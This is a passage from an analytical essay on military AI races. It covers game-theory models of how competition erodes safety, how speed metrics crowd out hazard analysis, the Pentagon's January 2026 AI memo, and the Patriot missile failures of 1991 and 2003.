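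Both states do badly in the close race, which is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to its rival. If the rival stood aside and the leader took every precaution, the leader would get 1 and the rival 0.5. But the leader has little reason to trust a promise to stand aside, because once the leader has committed to complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.9. Winning that way is worth far more to the rival than the 0.5 it would get by standing aside.

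Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows what their formulas give for an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
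| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. When every team's capability is known to all, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. When teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, a team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose by cutting its safety, since its own precautions matter only if it wins. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a newer model in which splitting an industry among more developers also shifts its resources towards speed.

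In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team then knows that it is in a close race or that it is weak. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the values used in the model. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range up to 2, the order in the table reverses for two teams, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

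This result partly depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. In their model, states that learn about each other's capability compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are nearly decisive, so the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. An intelligence service that correctly reports a rival's weakness could therefore make a race safer.

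### When safer technology doesn't lower the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that better safety technology can make things worse. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

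In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20 percent, both can wait, and if the second state catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If engineers reduce the risk from 21 to 16 percent, each use is safer, but the total chance of disaster rises because the states use the technology when they would previously have waited.

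A large enough improvement still lowers the total risk. Improvements also help sooner when enmity is high, because bitter enemies are already deploying their most powerful versions and can't become much more reckless. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates for any real weapon, and Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous possible outcome. But the mechanism is plausible for autonomous weapons. If governments hold back mainly because they fear horrific mistakes, partly reducing those mistakes could persuade them to deploy a weapon that is still quite dangerous.

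Stafford and colleagues also disagree with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a small lead is always more dangerous than a large one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind may gamble on technology it barely understands if it hates losing and has a reasonable chance of success. It becomes more careful once it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The models differ because states in the later one can wait and learn, whereas teams in the earlier one choose their level of safety only once. Military programmes usually run for years and go through many versions, so the later model probably fits them better.

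### How much being first is worth

All these models assume that the winner gets something valuable. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that there is no AI arms race, partly because military spending on AI is far too small to count as one. Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He described the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology best. He thinks that working out how to use tanks and aircraft mattered more for armies than getting them first.

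If Scharre is right, a state gains less than the models assume by getting a new system a few months before its rival. It might even gain by testing longer, since soldiers who distrust a system won't use it. But low spending doesn't show that states are careful, since an army can skimp on testing a cheap drone as easily as an expensive one. Scharre still worries that states which believe they are in an arms race will cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

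Scharre also sees a race in the speed of combat. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles, because people can't react in time. He expects such automation to spread over several decades, even among officers who would prefer to keep people in control, because a side that decides faster can win even if some of its decisions are bad. After trading algorithms caused sudden crashes, stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but nobody has an equivalent for a war between two enemies. The advantage in this race comes from reacting first in each engagement, so it doesn't disappear when both sides own the same technology.

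For general-purpose AI, a lead may not last long enough to be worth much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a temporary lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A smaller prize should reduce the pressure to cut safety. But the same figures could support the opposite conclusion, because they also suggest a close race, which increases that pressure in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The figures also measure only model performance, and a military that is much better at using AI could keep an advantage even if its rival had equally good software.

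### What safety costs

States would not neglect safety to win even a valuable prize if safety work took no time. Abiri argues that deregulation often fails to speed up innovation. He reports that companies find well-designed rules make their development smoother, and that investors prefer markets with clear rules to those where liability is unclear. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and it doesn't show that a particular weapons trial takes no time. A six-month test under jamming delays a drone by six months unless engineers can do it alongside other work. But the test may save time later by revealing a fault before the factory has built a thousand drones.

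States can set formal limits on risk even during a serious rivalry. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the United States developed its methods for analysing and limiting the risks of powerful technologies during the Cold War, while it was trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Those methods still guide the evaluation of defence systems.

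President Eisenhower faced this trade-off in the same period, when he allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without asking him if the Soviet Union invaded. According to Stafford and colleagues, he wanted them to be able to respond quickly even if communications failed, but he knew that a subordinate's foolish decision might start a nuclear war. Locks that require a code before a warhead can detonate involve a similar trade-off, because they prevent unauthorised use but could delay an authorised launch. The United States still studied these risks, but rivalry affected which ones the president accepted.

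### What each side expects of the other

The fear that a rival will skip safety is easier to study in a laboratory than in a defence ministry. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people to play a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either "Safe" development and moved one step, or "Unsafe" development, moved one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

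The experimenters predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. A test of each player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned further analysis, people were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

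The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, though its players stood to lose a bonus, which is very different from losing a war. An opponent's safe choice also made players more likely to switch to Safe, which suggests a way out of the race. Whether states could do the same depends on what they think they would lose in a disaster.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the harm from an accident, so a state that pauses for safety always loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the work of other researchers who see a "trust dilemma" instead. They count war and loss of control among the dangers of racing, so each state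 would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the size of the danger can decide between these outcomes. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when that risk is low, but when it is high the leader waits, out of self-interest, for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

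Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model, because a company that hides its progress can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that ignorance is safest, because each team in that model chooses only once, so knowing about a rival can only affect how far it cuts safety. When companies keep watching each other, each can respond if the other speeds up, which gives both a reason to hold back. The newer result is worrying for military programmes, which are often secret and last for years.

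### Accidents that spread

Self-interested restraint also requires that an accident hurt the state that caused it. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that superiority is not the same as security. He expects complex, opaque and interconnected new technologies to lead to accidents, unexpected effects and sabotage. He adds that the danger grows as technology spreads to states or groups with lower safety standards. A country that wins a race can therefore still be harmed by its own invention or by someone else's careless copy of it.

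Criminals have already stolen cyberweapons from the American government and used them around the world, as Stafford and colleagues recount. Genetic evidence suggests that the influenza virus behind the 1977–1978 epidemic came from a research laboratory, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An AI system that wrongly reported an imminent attack could do even more harm, since it might start a war that neither side wanted.

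Many failures of military AI would not spread in this way. A loitering munition that loses contact with its operator and hits a market harms the people there, who may be citizens of the enemy state or of neither side. Its owner suffers mainly through lost weapons, bad publicity or retaliation. The shared danger that makes companies pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be weak, and the owner might accept risks that it would never accept for its own cities. Even harm to its own people may not slow a military. Stafford and colleagues, citing Danzig, report that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil as the military moved quickly from biplanes to jets in the Second World War.

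Abiri makes a similar argument against racing without safeguards. He argues that weaker rules would help an enemy spread false information in the near term, and later make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons. In the longer term, he warns, states might deploy AI they can't control. This is a strong objection to removing safeguards from widely available models, because an enemy can use those models too. It is less persuasive for a weapon that only one army has, because the state that skips a test may gain speed while someone else bears most of the risk.

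### A single national project

If competition makes developers neglect safety, having fewer competitors might help, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. In their model, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent in the example where all teams know each other's capabilities. A government could try this by taking control of its country's most advanced AI work. In 2024 an American congressional commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive tasks.

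A merged American project would still have foreign rivals, and governments may hate losing to each other more than companies do. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1 as the five teams became two, the same formulas would again give a 67 percent chance of disaster, so the merger would barely have reduced the risk. It would still stop American companies from racing each other, and a government could probably protect the project's software from foreign spies better than the companies can.

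*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features if it does. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to present evidence of safety before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid training a new model. The team estimating the risks would be separate from the people managing them. Another group would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.

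Such an agreement would address the foreign rivalry, while the other features mostly address mistakes inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they find compelling evidence that they can't build AGI safely. That would be difficult for officials whose mandate was to beat China, especially if they didn't know how far China had got. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts, and no government has tried them on an AGI project.

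The Manhattan Project shows that a centralised effort can take a safety concern seriously and still hurry. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team showed this was improbable, but some physicists remained worried until after the first test in 1945. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

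## Whether speed metrics crowd out safety criteria

Officials who think they are in a race usually turn that belief into deadlines and measures of progress for the people who run programmes. Measuring speed can draw effort away from safety even if nobody wants it to, because managers have limited time and their superiors can count the days until delivery more easily than the accidents prevented.

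Crowding out happens when people put less effort into one goal because their superiors measure and reward another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a well-known economic model of it. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

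In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can't see how much effort goes into each. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and some tasks have no measure at all. With one measured task, the worker receives

wage = α × measured result + β,

where β is a fixed salary and α is the extra pay for each unit of the measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a salary alone. In their simplest case, an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer one task and will divide the hours as the employer asks. If α is above zero, the worker puts every hour into the measured task. An employer who can't do without the unmeasured task should therefore pay a plain salary, even if the other task has an excellent measure.

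### A manager with 100 hours

Suppose the manager of the loitering munition programme has 100 hours to divide between fielding the weapon quickly and hazard analysis, which looks for ways the weapon could cause unintended harm. Let the value of this work to the army, in points, be the hours spent on speed times the hours spent on hazard analysis, divided by 25. An equal split is worth 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 points. Spending all 100 hours on one task is worth nothing, because the army gets either a weapon that nobody has checked or no weapon.

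A manager on a fixed salary who has 100 hours to divide between speed and safety, and doesn't mind which he works on, will split the time equally if his superiors ask him to. If they then start ranking managers by days saved, and he cares at all about his rank, he will spend all 100 hours on speed.

Real managers usually do care whether their weapon hits a market. Suppose this manager's satisfaction from h hours of hazard analysis is worth 16√h points to him, so each extra hour satisfies him less than the one before. His superiors give him a points of credit for each hour he spends on speed. He chooses h to make

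16√h + a × (100 − h)

as large as possible, which gives h = 64 ÷ a², up to a maximum of 100 hours.

| Credit for an hour on speed (a) | Hours on hazard analysis | Hours on speed | Value to the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 84 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 15 |

Some credit for speed helps in this example, because without it the manager would spend all his time analysing hazards. Doubling the credit from 1 to 2 cuts his hazard analysis by three-quarters. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom write that a contractor who owns his equipment may look after it too carefully, and that higher pay for output can correct this.

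The effect of a new speed metric therefore depends on how cautious officials were before it. Palantir's Shyam Sankar thinks they were far too slow. In *The Last Supper Is Over* (2026), he complains that the Pentagon took 18 months after ChatGPT came out to approve OpenAI's technology even for unclassified work. Palantir sells AI to the Pentagon and would gain from quicker approvals, but 18 months is still a long time to approve software for tasks like drafting memos.

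### When crowding out does not occur

A manager who cares only about speed will still do hazard analysis if it saves time. If each of the first 30 hours of analysis prevents two hours of repairs before delivery, he will do all 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewards for a measured task should be stronger when the work also makes the unmeasured task easier. But this manager has reason to look only for faults that would delay delivery, not for those that would first appear two years later.

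Superiors can also prevent crowding out by measuring safety as well as speed. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the same reasoning explains why contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home improvements seldom do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, but homeowners often can't, so a bonus for speed might get them quick, careless work. If superiors can't measure safety well enough, they can keep the rewards for speed weak.

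Another solution is to give the tasks to different people. In the model, an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, along with strong incentives, and give the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The army could reward its manager for speed and employ a separate tester whose career doesn't depend on the delivery date. The tester would need some power to stop or delay the weapon, since a manager in a hurry could ignore a report.

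Finally, a rule can set a minimum. Suppose the manager gets 2 points of credit for each hour on speed, but a rule requires 40 hours of hazard analysis. He does exactly 40, and the work is worth 96 points to the army. A waiver would reduce that to 54. A rule can also be too strict, because if it required 90 hours, the work would be worth only 36 points and a waiver would improve it. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, though the rules in their model forbid distractions and don't require a minimum amount of work.

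### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He describes military AI as a race and orders seven "pace-setting projects". They include Swarm Forge, to find new ways to fight with AI; Agent Network, to develop software agents for managing battles; and GenAI.mil, to give staff access to commercial language models. Each project has a single leader who must demonstrate progress every month, and users were to carry out the first demonstrations within six months.

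| Item in the memo | What Hegseth orders | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and cycle time | The CDAO must create metrics for the seven projects and focus on them in monthly reports | Measured |
| Speed and impact of other AI efforts | The CDAO must track and rank them | Measured |
| Usage and mission impact | The CDAO must create metrics, which will "principally" decide future funding | Measured and tied to money |
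| AI in exercises | The Pentagon's cost office must review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy | Tied to money |
| New models within 30 days of public release | The CDAO must arrange this with suppliers | Primary procurement criterion |
| Objectivity of models | The CDAO must set benchmarks within 90 days | Primary procurement criterion |
| Testing, certification and security approval | Officials must remove "blockers" | Can be waived unless a statute requires them |
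| Barrier Removal Board | It meets monthly, can waive non-statutory requirements and passes other obstacles upwards | Grants waivers |
| "Imperfect alignment" | Officials must accept that moving too slowly is the greater risk | A general instruction |

Hegseth's memo requires no measure of accidents, false identifications or near misses. He asks for "rapid and secure" development of office agents but sets no metric for security. A project leader who reads the memo therefore knows how superiors will judge speed but has to look elsewhere for any measure of safety. *The New Iron Triangle*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability and sacrificed reliability. It also finds an emphasis on speed in the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy and in Replicator, so the preference is older than Hegseth's memo. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s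 AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* similarly complains about how hastily officials are discarding regulations.

Speed doesn't seem to be the only criterion, since Hegseth also wants to know whether AI improves missions. A system that arrives early and achieves nothing should lose its funding. But his memo doesn't define "mission impact", so the phrase could support either a good safety measure or a bad one. If the CDAO counts only hits, it will favour the munition that keeps flying when jammed, but it may favour the one that shuts down if it subtracts unintended hits.

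The 30-day target rewards companies for delivering a new model quickly. It could also improve safety, because newer models sometimes correct the faults of older ones. But the 30 days have to cover any testing as well as delivery. Suppose installation and security checks take 20 days. Testers then have 10 days to examine a model that may behave differently from the last one they tested. They could work faster by automating their tests or by examining a model before its public release, but Hegseth does not ask for either.

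Objectivity might work as a partial measure of reliability. Hegseth objects to "ideological 'tuning'" that stops models from giving truthful answers, and a model that invents a bridge endangers soldiers who need to cross a river. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but in the institute's *Tech leader* he asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. A benchmark of political bias would reveal little about mistakes in those tasks. Hegseth also orders contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which restricts the limits that a supplier can impose.

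The passage on "blockers" is less clear than its critics suggest. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, testing, certification and hiring, among other things, as well as "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He presumably doesn't consider hiring a blocker, so he may mean obstacles that slow hiring and testing down. But "other policies" implies that the listed items are themselves blockers. His speech that month was no clearer. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed testing and contracting among the areas whose barriers the Pentagon now treats as "operational risks", and added that "we are blowing up these barriers".

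The Board's power to grant waivers matters more than the grammar. If a rule slows testing by requiring two offices to repeat the same test, a waiver can fix that without any loss of safety, but if testing is slow because there are too few testers, a waiver can speed up the programme only by reducing the testing. The Board can't waive a test that a statute requires. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", a phrase broad enough to cover the Pentagon's ethical principles and its directive on autonomous weapons, because both are the Pentagon's own policies. Sankar welcomes the Board because it can remove obstacles as well as study them, and describes its job as saying no to the bureaucracy.

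Hegseth's sentence on "imperfect alignment" may also be less dramatic than it sounds. If he means alignment in the AI researcher's sense, he is telling officials to field systems that may sometimes pursue the wrong objective. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for plans and policies that agree with one another, so he may be telling officials not to wait until every office agrees. He sets no limit on the risk under either reading. An official who wants to delay a munition that attacks tractors could still argue that this is a failure of safety or reliability, but a superior could easily cite the sentence in reply.

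### Faults that quick feedback finds

The best argument for the memo is that soldiers learn about software faster by using it than by waiting for a perfect test. Hegseth wants to collect feedback from operators within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. His projects are supposed to treat failure as a way to learn. This should work well for office software. If a language model fills in a travel form wrong, its user will probably notice the same day, and the mistake will do little harm.

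Large numbers of users also help to find rare faults, because they make more different requests than any test team could easily try. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 uses. A unit that tries it 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault, but a million uses would produce about 1,000 examples.

Delay has risks as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* points out that AI already predicts maintenance problems on some Air Force aircraft, and that the Pentagon still has safeguards such as human oversight. A tool that finds a failing part before take-off makes pilots safer, and another year of testing might lead to more deaths than the tool's mistakes would.

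Field feedback is much weaker for weapons and targeting. It reveals a fault only if somebody sees the result, recognises it as a mistake and reports it. If software labels a warehouse as a weapons store and an aircraft destroys it, the unit may never learn what was inside. People nearby would know, but they don't report to the company. An operator who trusts the software may also count a wrong recommendation as a success.

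Some faults appear only under conditions that operators haven't yet met. A drone may work perfectly in exercises and fail the first time an enemy uses a new decoy. Feedback would then arrive only after the failure, and every drone with the same software might have the same weakness. Engineers can find such a fault before combat by testing the drone against decoys, though they have to guess which decoys the enemy will use.

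Frequent updates make rare faults harder to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses in a row without seeing it. If a new model replaces the old one after 1,000 uses, some of the earlier evidence may still apply, but nobody knows how much, because a small change meant to improve one skill can weaken another.

Long testing doesn't catch everything either. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades. Its crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system, and an official inquiry found that they had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. Quick feedback might have saved the F/A-18's pilot if the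 Army had corrected the fault in the ten days after the Tornado's two crew were killed.

Kane and Chaudhry propose giving frequently updated models a provisional security approval and then monitoring them, because a full review may be out of date by the time it is finished. They would not relax a separate check of whether a model does what its supplier claims and how it fails. Their proposal fits the multi-task model well, since it reduces paperwork without letting a manager give up the work that is harder to measure.

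### Results since January

In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, announced that 1.5 million of its personnel were using AI, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). That is about half of the memo's target of three million people. But the Pentagon had made the use of GenAI.mil mandatory, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, which would raise the number of users whether or not the tool helped them. The figure therefore supports the view that officials respond to a usage metric, but it is poor evidence that the tool is useful or safe.

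The Pentagon has been much slower at adding new suppliers to the platform. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini and promised that other companies' models would soon follow. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, was still promising more models "within the next few months" in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The wait of nearly nine months suggests that a deadline in a memo has limited effect on the pace of contracts and security approvals, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target, which runs from the release of each new model.

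The change was faster on classified networks. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon increased the number of companies approved to supply advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation staff and facilities to match. This is closer to evidence of crowding out, but the metrics may not have caused the increase, because a dispute with Anthropic had also given officials a reason to find other suppliers quickly.

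The seven projects had until July to give their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. The second claim is slightly too broad, because MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon publicly launched Agent Network on 25 June and described some of its first uses, including predicting targets. A launch announcement is still much weaker evidence than a demonstration by soldiers.

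The launch also shows that officials still promise safety. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the Pentagon said Agent Network would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and leave targeting decisions to people. The promise would mean more if the Pentagon said how many wrong recommendations it would accept, or who could delay the project if there were too many.

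The public figures for Maven's speed are more recent than those for its accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry report that the American military used Maven with Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many identifications in the campaign were correct. They can't rule out a classified record, and Maven may have improved since 2024. But a count of targets would keep rising even if the software became less accurate.

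The Board's record is even harder to judge. The Pentagon apparently hasn't published a list of the Board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether they removed duplicate paperwork or important tests. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of non-statutory barriers over the past 18 months necessary and long overdue, but they also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security approval in under six months. If the survey is representative, the Board had not yet fixed one of the delays it was meant to fix. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, but the criticism here is that the Board did too little to speed up approvals.

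Two former heads of the Pentagon's AI centre doubted from the start that the reforms would work as planned. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Jack Shanahan liked the plan on paper but expected friction between offices with overlapping roles. His successor, Mike Groen, agreed and looked forward to officials writing code instead of drawing organisation charts.

In June 2026 President Trump gave safety a more prominent place in a national security memorandum on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as making assurance, the evidence that a system will behave acceptably, a term of the contract. AI must be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable and controllable, and officials could use these criteria to reject a product. But the memorandum also requires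 new models within a month, and Kane and Chaudhry note that it neither names an office to provide the assurance nor funds that work.

Hegseth was more specific about speed. Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a discussion whose participants praised his January memo for making named officials responsible for its tasks. In the multi-task model, a manager will favour a task with a deadline and a monthly report over one that no one is assigned to check.

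Congress tried to strengthen evaluation separately. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had set up none of them by August, although all three deadlines had passed. The focus on speed could explain this, since officials had a monthly report on speed and none on evaluation. But the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrations, which mattered much more to its leaders, so ordinary delay may explain it equally well.

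## Whether armed forces want safe weapons for their own reasons

Soldiers who use a weapon have a different interest from the manager who has to deliver it on time, because they may be standing next to it when it fails. The strongest argument against the critics starts from that interest:

1. An unsafe weapon sometimes kills its own side or fails when its owners need it.
2. Commanders will not use a weapon they do not trust, and an unused weapon adds nothing to capability.
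3. Commanders come to trust a weapon through evidence that it is safe, which takes time and money to collect.
4. A force that wants capability must therefore pay for safety.

If this is right, a military that pursues capability sensibly will end up with safe weapons even if nobody in charge values safety for its own sake.

The Pentagon published a strategy for adopting AI in November 2023. In presenting the strategy, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that safety was critical "because unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Clark, 2023, *DOD releases AI adoption strategy*). One of the strategy's goals was to strengthen governance and remove policy barriers.

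A munition that keeps flying when jammed is less safe than one that shuts down, but it hits more of its intended targets, so Hicks's claim is too strong if taken literally. Her claim is more plausible as a prediction that unsafe weapons eventually become ineffective, because they destroy what they should protect or people stop using them.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida in 2026 that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". According to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), other officials at his command described AI mainly as a way to relieve soldiers of routine work. Hegseth, their superior, had said in January that he wanted systems "without ideological constraints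 that limit lawful military applications".

Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, told AP that the public underestimates the military's caution. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, so they want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets. But an admiral can easily praise caution in a speech, and none of these officials said how much speed they would give up for it.

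Armed forces also appear able to buy AI without paying for the evidence that would justify trusting it. Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training troops need in order to trust it. Defence and AI companies helped to fund the report. Distrust does slow adoption, as when the warship captain in Steckler's study delayed a software update, but a military that adopts AI slowly is not necessarily paying for safety. Older weapons are a better test of whether armed forces will pay for it, because their failures and the repairs that followed are on record.

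### The Patriot in 1991

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

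The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers, and had to convert the count before it could predict where a missile would be next. It could store the result to only 24 binary digits, so each conversion lost a little precision, as happens when a third is written as 0.333. The error grew with the count, which kept rising until someone restarted the computer.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Error in where the radar looked (metres) |
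|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, stay in one place for only a few hours and shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. At Dhahran, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours and was facing a Scud, a much faster target. Its radar searched the wrong part of the sky, so it never tracked the missile.

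The Army had known about the fault for two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose its target at 50 percent, which it would reach after about 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20), but officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer every few hours would have solved the problem, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

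This case supports the first premise, since a fault in the weapon left soldiers undefended. The Army's engineers had a correction within five days, which shows that the Army wanted to fix the fault. But it had been less willing to look for faults. American commanders had portable recorders that could have measured how their Patriots performed, but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, which is how the Army learned of the problem. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check for other faults that long running times might cause.

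### The Patriot in 2003

In the Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its view after using the mode against Scuds in 1991, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. By 2003 the Army had improved the Patriot's defences against missiles and relied more on automatic mode.

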